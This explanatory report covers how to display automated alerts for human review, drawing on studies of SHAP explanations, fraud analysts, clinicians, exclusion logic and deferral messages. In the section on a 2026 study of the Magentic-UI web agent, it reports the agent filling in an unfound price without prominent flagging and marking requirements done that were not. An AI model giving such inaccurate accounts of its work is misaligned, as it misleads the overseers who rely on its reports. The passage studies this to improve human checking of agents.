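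With these numbers the reviewer can redo the whole calculation, and the margin shows how sensitive the result is to small errors in them. Here a baseline of 83 would have prevented the alert, so the three earlier results are worth checking. Suppose the ward record shows that the nurse took the sample that gave 71 from an arm with a drip, which can dilute the blood. Without that result the median is 84, the ratio is 1.48 and the rule does not fire.

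A reviewer can use the margin to judge how easily a faulty value could have set off the alert, and so how much time to spend checking the inputs. A small margin doesn't mean that the patient is well, because a ratio of 1.48 may worry a doctor almost as much as 1.55.

The row for the other conditions is there because a reviewer could take a blank for a negative result.

The software should also store the values it used when the rule ran. By 11 March 2026, the result of 71 is more than a year old, and a screen that recalculates the baseline whenever someone opens the alert will show a ratio of 1.48 next to a threshold of 1.50. A reviewer who opens it that day may conclude that the software is broken. The wording of the condition should come from the rule that is running, since a laboratory's version can differ from the published one.

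### Why a trained model has no rule to show

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, describe a large online retailer's fraud model, which scores each payment from 0 to 1,000. The retailer automatically approves payments below 500 and rejects those above 617, and most of those in between go to human analysts.

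Displaying "score 560, review band 500 to 617" would accurately explain why the analyst received the case, but the analyst couldn't check the score itself. The model is a random forest, which combines the outputs of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the payment. Printing every tree would show exactly how the model produced the score, but an analyst with about a minute per payment couldn't use that much detail.

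### What a feature attribution shows

Designers therefore tend to use feature attribution, which gives each input a number showing how far it raised or lowered the case's score. A widely used method is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which divides the difference between the case's score and the model's average score among the inputs.

Suppose a model predicts kidney injury from creatinine and blood pressure. Its average score is 0.20 and this patient's is 0.80, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.60 between the two inputs. The score is 0.50 when the software uses only the patient's creatinine and averages over possible blood pressures. It is 0.30 when the software uses only the patient's blood pressure and averages over possible creatinine values. If creatinine is added first, it contributes 0.30 and blood pressure then contributes 0.30. If blood pressure is added first, it contributes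 0.10 and creatinine then contributes 0.50. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives creatinine 0.40 and blood pressure 0.20.

For n inputs, the value for input i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here S runs over every group of inputs that leaves out i, and v(S) is the score with only that group filled in. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. Thirteen inputs can be ordered in more than six billion ways, so practical methods avoid going through every order. TreeSHAP, for instance, uses the structure of decision trees to compute the exact values quickly.

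Suppose someone swapped two blood tubes, and the creatinine value belongs to another patient. SHAP still attributes 0.40 to creatinine, correctly, because the value did raise the score by that much. An attribution describes how the model calculated the score, so it can't show whether the inputs are true.

The conclusion can also be wrong when every input is right. Jenna Wiens, a computer scientist quoted in the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, gives the example of records in which doctors have underdiagnosed heart failure in women. A model trained on them could learn that being female lowers the risk. SHAP would then report a negative value for "female", which would accurately describe the model's formula even though the formula is wrong.

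An attribution can still expose a fault if the screen shows each input's value next to its contribution. For example, "Temperature 0, +0.35" would look odd to most nurses. But they would spot the fault from the temperature value, which a plain list of inputs would also show.

### Students and fraud analysts

In *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) ran an early test on a task close to alert review, asking 159 participants to decide whether a model's positive predictions were right. In the first experiment, 102 undergraduates judged predictions that a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw ten cases twice, first with five facts about the person and the model's confidence, then with SHAP values added. Accuracy was 59% without SHAP and 61% with it. A further test put the true difference within five points, which is evidence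 that any effect was small. Showing each case twice may have reduced the effect, however, because students could keep their first answer.

The second experiment avoided this by showing all the information at once. Fifty-seven people, mainly graduate students with basic knowledge of SHAP, judged predictions about school pupils' mathematics results from 13 inputs. Weerts and colleagues again found no significant effect on accuracy or mental effort, but this time the estimate was very imprecise. For an explanation that neither matched nor contradicted people's intuitions, the 95% range ran from about half to 2.6 times the odds of a right answer.

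Seeing SHAP values changed what people paid attention to. For one pupil with a large SHAP value for absences, 11 of the 29 people who saw that value mentioned absences in their reasons, compared with 2 of the 20 who didn't see it. The explanations seemed to affect people's reasoning in five of the 14 cases. Paying more attention to an input helps only if that input distinguishes correct alerts from incorrect ones.

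Two later studies used three professional fraud analysts and real payments from the retailer's review band, where the model is least certain. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) first showed the analysts only the payment details, then added the model's score, and finally added the six inputs with the largest attributions. They selected payments so that half were fraudulent and guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was 62% with the details alone, 51% with the score, and 57% to 60% with explanations, depending on the method. The explanations may have restored some of the accuracy lost when the score was added, but that gain was not statistically significant.

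Amarasinghe and colleagues brought the same three analysts back and made the task more like their job by setting fraud at its real rate of 15% and letting them escalate a payment to a senior colleague. Two conditions used sham explanations, one listing random inputs and the other irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time stamp. For the main measure, the researchers counted a missed fraud as a loss of three times the payment's value and a blocked honest payment as a loss of 0.8 times, and expressed the total as a share of the revenue from perfect decisions.

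| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Average time | Fraud caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment details only | 9.5% | 79 s | 48.6% |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 s | 49.3% |
| With SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s | 38.4% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s | 40.5% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 58 s | 38.7% |
| With random inputs | 9.0% | 56 s | 38.7% |
| With irrelevant inputs | 9.7% | 62 s | 29.9% |

TreeInterpreter and LIME are two other attribution methods. The times include a ten-minute penalty for each escalated payment. Showing the analysts only the score saved a lot of time. Adding real explanations slowed them down again without reducing the losses, and they did about as well with sham explanations. The fall in fraud caught was not statistically significant, because each condition contained only about 75 frauds.

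The analysts could tell the sham explanations from the real ones. With the shams, they rated the information as worse and felt less sure of their decisions, but their results hardly changed. Real explanations made them feel more sure, and they reported being certain in 36% of cases with LIME, against 24% with the score alone. LIME had the highest losses in the table, but a company that had asked the analysts whether the explanations helped would probably have kept it.

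The sample was very small, although its three participants were all the analysts available for this work. The conditions also ran one after another with the shams near the end, so the analysts may have learned by then to skip the explanations. In interviews afterwards, they asked for explanations they could easily check against other parts of the data. One suggested putting all the important facts in a single window.

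### Clinicians and a biased model

Fraud near the model's threshold is hard to judge, so perhaps no explanation could have helped much there. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested explanations where they were more likely to help, by building models with a flaw that the explanation displayed. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

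Half of the clinicians saw the X-ray with a heatmap highlighting the areas the model had relied on most. One of the biased models gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, which are not evidence of pneumonia.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. An ordinary model raised it by 2.9 points, or 4.4 with heatmaps. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with heatmaps. The heatmaps may therefore have recovered about 2 points of the loss, with a 95% range from −2.7 to 7.2. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave a loss of about 4 points.

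To benefit from such a heatmap, a clinician has to understand that it shows what the model used and realise that bones are the wrong evidence. The clinician then still has to diagnose the patient without help, because a heatmap of the collarbones doesn't show what is wrong with the lungs. The study also used written cases, with no patient to examine, so clinicians on a ward might recover from bad advice more often.

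Other studies of doctors had similar results. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% with a heatmap added. The further gain from the heatmap was not significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe for sepsis patients described on a screen. An AI suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, or 85 when it came with an explanation. The doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were had no relation to how closely they followed the advice. The best dose in these cases is disputed, so the experiment can show how much the AI influenced doctors but not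 whether they prescribed better.

### Two studies from 2026

Language models can explain their answers in fluent prose, which might work better than a list of numbers. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, tested this first on visual puzzles, in which students chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes. The AI was right on six of the ten puzzles in every condition. Twenty students saw its answer with a written explanation from a language model, 20 saw a heatmap, 20 saw the probability of each possible answer, and 20 saw only the answer.

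When the AI was wrong, students given written explanations still found the right answer in about 13 of 80 chances (16.2%), and students given probabilities did so in about 30 of 80 (37.5%). The differences among the four groups fell just short of significance (p = 0.055). The explanations came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the probabilities from a specialised puzzle solver, so some of the gap may come from the kinds of mistakes each model made. Overall accuracy was 53.5% to 60.5% across the four kinds of AI help, with no significant difference among them, compared with 24.6% for students working alone.

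The result reversed when another 80 students answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. This time all the predictions came from ChatGPT-5. Students who saw its written explanations agreed with 89.2% of its right answers but corrected only 47.5% of its errors. Their accuracy was 72.5%, against 48.5% for students who saw only the answer and 47.0% for those who saw probabilities. They were the only group to beat the 60% that the AI scored alone.

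The second study concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps and leave a record of their actions for a person to check. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web. Each involved 12 employees of a large technology firm. In the first, the participants and the agent together got the cost of family passes to the Seattle Aquarium wrong in 10 of 12 completed attempts. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and imputed an estimate without flagging it prominently, and only three people noticed.

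In the second experiment, people checked finished tasks with three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between designs and the list took longer to use. Several people who accepted a wrong result said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. An explanation of a model's calculation can lead people to make the same mistake, because a sensible method can still produce a wrong answer.

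The researchers then built an interface around the list, with links from each requirement to the matching step and screenshot. In the third experiment, people who recognised a wrong result took an average of 230 seconds with the new interface and 271 with the old one. Accuracy did not differ meaningfully, at 77% (37 of 48 judgements) with the new interface and 73% (35 of 48) with the old one. When people missed an error, their confidence averaged 4.8 on a seven-point scale with the new interface, compared with 3.6 with the old one.

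Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green check marks next to completed requirements may have misled participants. The marks followed the agent's own record, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as done also got a check mark. A kidney alert with a green tick beside "baseline found" would carry a similar risk if the baseline came from the diluted sample. The study had twelve participants, too few to measure these effects precisely. The researchers also wrote the lists and highlights by hand, and software might produce worse ones.

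### Does the explanation make the answer cheaper to check?

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, have a simple account of why explanations so often fail. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. Their best example is a maze. If an AI merely states that there is a way through, the person must either trust it or solve the maze. If it also draws the path, the person can follow the line and see within seconds whether it crosses a wall. (The check works in one direction only, since a bad path doesn't prove that no good one exists.)

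Fok and Weld list 29 earlier results, including those of Weerts and Jesus. They judged that the explanation helped people verify the AI's answer in five of them, including studies of mazes and trivia questions. In all five, the person and the AI together did better than either did alone. The same was true in three of the other 24, but in those three the pair also did better than either alone when the person saw just the AI's answer and confidence score.

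The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld sorted the experiments after the results were known. The LSAT result shows why this matters. They classed the written rationales in an earlier experiment on logic questions as not enabling verification. Cohen and colleagues also used logic questions, and reused expert rationales from that experiment for one of their groups, yet the language model's explanations raised students' accuracy above the AI's own. Perhaps the model's explanations were easier to check, but if we decide that only after seeing the scores, no result could disprove the theory.

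Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022) ran a fairer test in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, a series of experiments that varied how much effort checking took. When the task was harder to do alone, people used the explanations more and accepted fewer wrong answers than people who saw only the AI's prediction. They accepted more wrong answers when the explanation was harder to understand, and fewer when they were paid a bonus for correct work. People seem to weigh the effort of checking against the risk of being wrong, so blind trust isn't inevitable.

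These experiments are the best support for the verification argument, but Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) point out in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* that the experiments measured only how often people accepted wrong answers. A display that also led people to reject more right answers would have looked like a success. In their own experiment with 274 people, no style of explanation improved reliance compared with advice alone. Explanations that included examples of similar cases seemed to make the model easier to understand, but apparently did not make its answers easier to check, since people who saw these explanations relied more on its wrong advice.

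For the kidney alert, the argument strongly supports only part of the trigger display. Anyone can verify that 124 divided by 80 is more than 1.5, but this proves only that the rule fired as written. There is no quick way to prove whether the patient has an acute injury, as the Scottish specialist's unclassified cases showed. The display probably helps most with checking the baseline. If it links to each of the three earlier results, a reviewer can check them all in perhaps half a minute. If the same check requires logging in to a separate laboratory system, Vasconcelos's results suggest that a busy reviewer will often skip it.

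The same reasoning suggests that attributions would be better used to choose which facts appear first. A fraud analyst can't check "Address age, +0.12", but can confirm "Delivery address added 20 minutes before the order" through a link to the account history, and that fact is relevant to fraud however the model used it. This is close to what the three analysts asked for, though nobody has yet tested it on them. It would also fit the FDA's advice on independent review, which a list of contributions barely satisfies.

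### The case for keeping explanations

The LSAT experiment is good evidence that a written explanation can help people catch errors when they can check it against material in front of them, in this case the text of the question. Some alerts resemble that task. For example, if a benefits agency's system flags a claim because two documents contradict each other, it can quote both passages for the reviewer to compare.

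Most of the negative results also come from short trials of general-purpose methods. The fraud analysts got no feedback during the experiment, whereas in their normal work they regularly hear which cases they got wrong. With months of feedback, they might plausibly learn which explanations deserve attention, but they could equally learn to ignore all of them.

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) reports that explanations improved accuracy, but the participants saw only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. In such a test, explanations that only make people more likely to follow that advice will also raise accuracy.

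The strongest argument for explanations is that they could help developers, rather than reviewers, find faults in a model. Fok and Weld limit their claim to decisions about single cases and leave open whether explanations help with finding such faults. A clinician may think little of one heatmap with bright collarbones, but a developer who looks through 500 of them will probably notice that the model is inferring the patient's age. A hospital could therefore store an attribution with every alert for the staff who maintain the model, and keep it off the reviewer's screen until a test that includes wrong alerts shows that it helps reviewers.

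## Showing exclusion criteria and the limits of the system's scope

A reviewer who has checked the trigger knows that the rule fired as written, but not whether the rule was meant for this patient. In the kidney example, 140 of the 400 wrong alerts concern dialysis patients, and the arithmetic can be right in every one. Designers handle such patients with exclusion criteria. They then have to decide what the reviewer sees when a criterion applies, and what happens when the record doesn't show whether it applies.

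### Hiding excluded cases or showing them

A rule with exclusions fires when its trigger is met and none of its exclusions applies. Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, describe a typical list of exclusions for a sepsis alert at two emergency departments in San Diego. The alert goes to a nurse when an adult's risk score passes a threshold, unless the patient has died, gone home, moved out of the emergency nurses' care, switched to comfort care, or already started the hospital's standard sepsis treatment. If treatment has started, the score may well be right and the alert is merely late. An exclusion for dialysis is different, because dialysis makes the kidney assessment unreliable. A screen that shows only "excluded" doesn't tell the reviewer whether the alert is late or the assessment is unreliable.

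Most systems suppress an alert when an exclusion applies, with good reason, since well-chosen exclusions spare people false alerts. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports that prescribers at one large teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions. One cause of the false alerts was that the software ignored facts about the individual patient, such as the QTc interval, a measurement from a heart tracing.

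A wrong exclusion also suppresses alerts without any visible sign. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that suggested treatment for smokers unless they were already taking a drug to help them quit. The list of these drugs included varenicline in any form. In 2021 a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes came on the market, the drug database automatically added it to the list, and smokers who used the spray stopped triggering the alert. One of the researchers found the fault after happening to see a Facebook advert for the spray. Several organisations made a similar mistake with timolol, a beta-blocker in eye drops for glaucoma. The drops suppressed an alert that recommended beta-blockers for heart patients.

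Wright and colleagues collected nine such faults, so their series can't show how common wrong exclusions are. Users can't complain about an alert that never appears. Their comments exposed three of the nine faults, and in all three the alert had appeared when it shouldn't have.

Showing every excluded case in the normal queue would bring back the alert fatigue. A compromise is to list these cases separately, each with the exclusion criterion and the fact that met it. Most pharmacists would notice the error in "No alert: already taking varenicline (nasal spray, for dry eyes)" but not in "No alert: already on treatment". Someone still has to read the list. If 5% of the exclusions are wrong, a random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of containing at least one error, so a small regular check could find a fault of that size fairly soon.

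### Met, not met or unknown

The 140 dialysis patients have the opposite problem, because the exclusion should have stopped their alerts but their records don't mention dialysis. Software that allows only "yes" and "no" must record one of them for these patients, even though nobody knows which is correct.

The usual solution is three-valued logic, in which each criterion is met, not met or unknown. Databases and HL7's *Clinical Quality Language Release 1*, a standard language for writing clinical rules, both use it and represent "unknown" with a special value called null. In the truth tables in *Logical Operators*, a documentation page for the PostgreSQL database, a result is unknown only if it depends on the missing fact. "False and unknown" is false, because no value of the missing fact could make both parts true. "True and unknown" is unknown, and so is "not unknown".

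For an alert that requires the trigger and the absence of an exclusion, this gives:

| Trigger | Exclusion | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Met | Not met | Alert |
| Met | Met | No alert, excluded |
| Met | Unknown | Undecided |
| Not met | Met, not met or unknown | No alert |
| Unknown | Met | No alert, excluded |
| Unknown | Not met or unknown | Undecided |

A patient has a creatinine of 124, a baseline of 80 and an empty dialysis field. The ratio is 1.55, which meets the trigger, but it is unknown whether the dialysis exclusion applies. The alert should fire if the patient is not on dialysis and should not fire if the patient is. The screen should therefore mark the alert as undecided, so that the reviewer asks the patient or refers the case.

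The table also shows when the software doesn't need to prompt for missing information. If today's creatinine were 100, the ratio would be 1.25, so the patient's dialysis status wouldn't matter. Likewise, if the record shows that one of the rule's several exclusions is met, the others don't matter.

### How a query loses the unknowns

A programmer can easily write a rule that looks correct but never produces "undecided". Suppose a hospital stores dialysis status in a yes/no column, and a programmer queries the database for patients `WHERE ratio >= 1.5 AND NOT on_dialysis`. The database returns only rows for which the whole condition is true. If a patient's ratio is at least 1.5 but the dialysis field is empty, the condition is null and the query leaves the patient out. No alert appears, and there is no record that the rule was undecided.

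Suppose instead that the hospital stores each dialysis session as a separate record, and the rule checks whether any exist. In HL7's language, `exists` returns false for an empty list. "No dialysis exists" is then true, and the alert fires as if someone had confirmed that the patient isn't on dialysis. The same patient, with the same information missing, gets an alert with one hospital's database but not with the other's. The 140 false alerts in the example could arise this way. The first case would be worse, because it would also suppress correct alerts for patients whose field is empty.

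How a rule treats missing data also depends on small details of the language. If the status is missing, comparing it with "on dialysis" using `=` gives null, but using the looser operator `~` gives false. `AllTrue`, which tests whether every item in a list is true, returns true for an empty list. A rule that uses it to check whether the patient answered no to every screening question about dialysis could therefore pass a patient whom nobody asked.

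HL7 handles partial dates more carefully. Suppose the rule excludes anyone who has had dialysis since 1 February 2026. If a record gives the last session only as "2026", the comparison returns null, because the session could have been before or after 1 February. If it gives "2024", the comparison returns false.

A safer query sorts patients into three groups (alert, excluded and undecided) and sends the undecided cases to a person for review. Developers can test it by creating, for each criterion, a fictional patient whose record leaves that criterion blank.

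### Too many unknowns

Strict three-valued logic leaves an alert undecided when the patient's dialysis status is missing, and hospitals seldom record that a patient is *not* on dialysis. If none of the patients behind the 1,000 alerts in the example has a recorded status, all 1,000 alerts become undecided, although 860 concern patients who are not on dialysis. Reviewers would soon learn to ignore the "undecided" label.

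For a rare treatment, an empty record is usually fair evidence that the patient isn't receiving it. The strength of that evidence depends on where the software looked. Finding nothing in a search that included the regional dialysis unit's records is much stronger evidence than finding nothing in one hospital's records, and a search that failed because the connection was down is no evidence. openEHR, a standard for health records, has a separate marker for missing data. Its designers took the idea partly from industrial control systems, which show the operator when a reading is out of date or wrong because of a technical fault.

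A designer could therefore keep "undecided" for cases where the search failed or something in the record points to dialysis, such as a letter from a kidney clinic. The other alerts would show a line such as "no dialysis found in hospital or regional records". Drawing this boundary is a clinical judgement, since it means accepting false alerts for some dialysis patients.

### A third category in trial screening

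Screening patients for clinical trials involves the same three outcomes. Kern (2026), in *TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity*, cites earlier matching systems that could not classify 20% to 25% of patients because data were missing or unclear. TrialTriage uses a language model to extract seven facts from a short case description, including age, diagnosis and liver tests. Fixed rules then label the patient eligible, not eligible or ambiguous. For an ambiguous case, the system emails the investigator for the missing fact and reruns the rules on the reply. If two requests in 48 hours bring no answer, the case goes to manual review.

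Kern tested the system on 90 synthetic cases written by three language models, and in the final run it classified all of them correctly. The system had at first disagreed with the answer key on more than half of one model's cases because the rules accepted "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer", so Kern added the second term. Kern tested the email loop on only six ambiguous cases, answering as the investigator. Four replies supplied the missing facts and settled the case, and two did not.

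Five experienced reviewers classified 30 of the synthetic cases by hand and made 5 errors in 150 classifications. In two of the errors, reviewers gave a definite answer although data were missing. One marked a patient with no bilirubin result as not eligible, and another accepted a patient whose notes described physical fitness in words but lacked the required score. In the other three, reviewers accepted patients who were outside a stated limit, such as an 83-year-old in a trial with a maximum age of 80. The reviewers had written instructions to mark missing data as ambiguous, so the first two errors suggest that such an instruction won't always stop people from guessing. The error rate for ambiguous cases, 4%, is very uncertain because it is based on only 50 judgements.

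Kern's instructions were also stricter than the truth table. They classed any case with missing data as ambiguous, but an 83-year-old with no bilirubin result is ineligible whatever the bilirubin level. An email about that patient would waste the investigator's time.

The study doesn't test whether a three-way display improves review, because every reviewer had the third category and none saw the system's labels on screen. Its records were also two or three sentences written by a language model, and real records are longer and messier.

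### Patients unlike the training data

A trained model rarely comes with a complete list of exclusions. Its developers may know that they trained it only on adults, but they can't list every unusual combination of values missing from its training data. The model will still calculate a score for a patient with one of those combinations.

COMPOSER, the sepsis system in San Diego, checks whether a case resembles past examples before scoring it. *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system condenses the patient's measurements into a short list of numbers, then compares these with two stored collections of examples, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without. If the case is similar enough, the model calculates a risk score. Otherwise it labels the case indeterminate.

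The method, conformal prediction, expresses "similar enough" as a percentage. Suppose, to simplify, that the software has 999 stored examples and only 9 are at least as unusual as the new patient. Counting the new patient, that makes 10 in 1,000, or 1%. If the developers set the cut-off at 5%, the software rejects the case.

Shashikumar and colleagues ran COMPOSER on old records with more than six million possible prediction points. It labelled roughly 20% of these points indeterminate in patients without sepsis and 8% in patients with it. In the median group of patients, COMPOSER rejected every prediction in the relevant period for 1.1% of those with sepsis. It gave 78% to 86% fewer false alarms than an ordinary neural network on patients from a second hospital, but the two also differed in other ways, so the indeterminate label may not account for the whole reduction.

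Shashikumar and colleagues admit that it isn't obvious how users should treat an indeterminate case differently from a low score. They suggest splitting the label by cause, so that a case with many missing values could come with advice to order tests. This seems much more useful than a single label. A borderline case is different, because the model may have been trained on many similar patients and still be uncertain. A follow-up study, *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*, handles unfamiliar and borderline cases separately. COMPOSER still rejects unfamiliar cases, while a language model evaluates 19 possible diagnoses for patients whose scores fall in an uncertain range.

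Boussina and colleagues compared 5,065 sepsis patients from before COMPOSER's launch with 1,152 from afterwards. In-hospital mortality after the launch was 9.5%, while a statistical model predicted 11.4% without the alert. This is encouraging, but the study was not randomised and only one of the two hospitals had a significant fall in mortality.

The COMPOSER study can't show whether the indeterminate label contributed to the results, because the hospitals never ran COMPOSER without the label and the paper gives no separate results for indeterminate patients. The alert fires only when a score passes the threshold, and the paper describes no message for a case without a score. A nurse would presumably see nothing, just as for a patient at low risk. If so, the hospitals used the label to suppress alerts, and the study provides no evidence of how people respond to seeing it.

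Technical choices can also change how many cases a system passes to people. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) compares eight set-ups of the language model GPT-4o that sorted 1,200 questions to British prime ministers into policy topics. Accuracy ranged only from 68.2% to 70.3%, but a rule that sent every output with a score below 0.99 to a human flagged 0.9% of outputs in one set-up and 41.0% in another. The scores were not calibrated probabilities of being right, and no reviewers took part. A hospital that changes its model should therefore check how often the label appears rather than assume that the old cut-off still works the same way.

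### Telling people that the system has not decided

Shashikumar and colleagues expect that even a simple flag will help people catch mistakes, and cite an experiment on apartment prices. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), 800 people recruited online estimated prices with the help of a model. Two of the apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overpriced them because it added $350,000 for every bathroom. Half the participants saw a red message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms. For both apartments, those who saw the message moved further from the model's price than those who didn't.

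That message was far more specific than "indeterminate", because it named the odd feature and asked people to take it into account. It also appeared only when the model was badly wrong, so the experiment can't show whether people would have rejected a good price that carried the same warning.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested a message telling people that an AI had deferred, or left the decision to them. They showed 198 lay people 80 photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti and asked whether each contained an animal. The AI had deferred on all 80, and the researchers chose them so that its prediction was right for half of them. Each participant saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with the deferral message, 20 with the AI's prediction and 20 with both.

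People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% with the deferral message alone. Adding the AI's prediction removed most of that gain. The published averages imply accuracy of about 59% with both messages and 56% to 57% with the prediction alone. When people saw only the prediction, their accuracy on photographs the AI got wrong fell to 41.9%, which is worse than guessing. Correct predictions raised accuracy less than wrong predictions lowered it, because people already tended to agree with the AI on the photographs it got right.

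Bondi and colleagues think the deferral message may have made people look more carefully, but they didn't measure how long people took. They also doubt that the result will hold for other tasks or for experts. Still, the result is a good reason not to print a rejected score in small type under the word "indeterminate".

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) report a more troubling result from clinicians. They gave 259 clinicians written cases of acute respiratory failure. The three possible causes were the same as in the group's earlier experiment with biased models, and a patient could have any combination of them. This time the clinicians also chose treatments. One group saw all the AI's predictions. The other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of every wrong prediction and a few right ones.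 The figures below cover only the conditions for which the system would defer.

| What the clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Treated without the condition | Left untreated with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| The AI's prediction, usually wrong | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| "The model defers to you" | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral prevented the extra needless treatments, but clinicians who saw the deferral message left as many patients untreated as those who saw mostly wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have read the deferral as "no diagnosis", or given more thought to the conditions for which a prediction was visible. They missed treatments even though everyone in the group had first confirmed that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who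 had never used such a tool and by 2 among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison. The deferral mechanism also used the known diagnoses to identify wrong predictions, which no real system can do. Even so, the experiment resembles working with a review screen that reports several findings at once. If "sepsis: high risk" appears above "kidney injury: undecided", a busy doctor may treat the sepsis and forget the kidneys. Wording such as "kidney injury not assessed, dialysis status unknown, still needs a decision" might prevent this, but the experiment tested only one message.

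### Explaining the limits in advance

Developers could instead explain a system's limits during training or on a help page. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 418 people in the UK, who rated 15 predictions from an AI that looks for skin cancer. Before starting, one group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction. Other groups saw examples of confident predictions, uncertain ones or both, and one group saw no examples.

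Explaining the limits had no reliable effect on trust in the system as a whole. It did change ratings of single predictions compared with the group that saw no examples, but only on some measures. The set of cases people happened to get accounted for about a third of the variation in how closely these ratings matched the AI's actual performance, while the introduction accounted for about 3%. People didn't get better at judging the AI over the 15 cases.

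This suggests that a sentence in the training material will do little to help a reviewer recognise the one alert in fifty to which it applies. The software can often check whether it applies and show the result beside the case. But Ventura and colleagues measured ratings of trust and accuracy, not decisions to accept or reject a prediction. Every group also saw a score on each case for how closely the image resembled the training data, so the study can't show whether a case-specific notice works better than a general warning.

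## Choosing colours and levels of severity or confidence

Designers often use colour to help reviewers notice an alert beside a case. Most people know red, amber and green from traffic lights, and a coloured mark takes up little room. However, the same colour can stand for how serious the case is, how sure the system is or how good the data are. Each calls for a different response, so a reviewer who mistakes one for another may do the wrong thing.

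### One light for three meanings

Suppose the hospital grades its kidney alerts as the English rule does, with stage 1 for a ratio of at least 1.5, stage 2 from 2 and stage 3 from 3. It also has a model that estimates how likely a kidney specialist is to agree that the injury is acute. To keep the screen simple, a designer combines all this into one light. It is red if the injury is severe and the system is sure, green if no alert fired, and amber otherwise. Here are four invented patients:

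| Patient | How serious | How sure | Data | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: creatinine 124, baseline 80 | Stage 1 | 90% | Complete | Amber |
| B: creatinine 330, baseline 110 | Stage 3 | 40%, because chronic disease may explain the rise | Complete | Amber |
| C: creatinine 150, baseline assumed to be 80 | Stage 1 if the assumption is right | Unknown | Baseline missing | Amber |
| D: creatinine 90, no baseline | Unknown | Unknown | Baseline missing | Green |

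Patient A needs a repeat test, probably within a day. Patient B should see a doctor soon, because a 40% chance of a stage 3 injury is more worrying than a near-certain mild injury. For patient C, someone should look for an older blood test. All three alerts are amber, and if most amber alerts are mild, like A's, reviewers will probably come to treat B's as mild too.

Patient D, the slight man whose true ratio is 1.8, has no earlier result on file, so his light stays green. This can happen whenever the light starts green and changes only when the software finds a problem, because anything that stops the software from finding problems leaves the light green.

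Lugtenberg, Weenink and colleagues (2015), in *Implementation of multiple-domain covering computerized decision support systems in primary care*, describe a Dutch system that compares patients' records with the national guidelines for family doctors. Its button is green by default and turns yellow when the recorded care differs from the advised care. The comparison relies on coded data, so the button could presumably stay green if a doctor typed a diagnosis only as free text. In one of the record systems the button could also be grey, which meant the user had to request the advice. One focus group participant had no idea what grey meant and thought something was wrong.

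### Red and amber in existing standards

Industries with long experience of coloured alarms mostly reserve red and amber for urgency. IEC 60601-1-8 is the international standard for alarms on medical electrical equipment, such as ventilators and heart monitors. It specifies a flashing red light for high priority, a flashing yellow light for medium priority, and a steady yellow or cyan light for low priority. Priority depends on how much harm could follow if nobody responds, and how soon, not on how likely the alarm is to be true.

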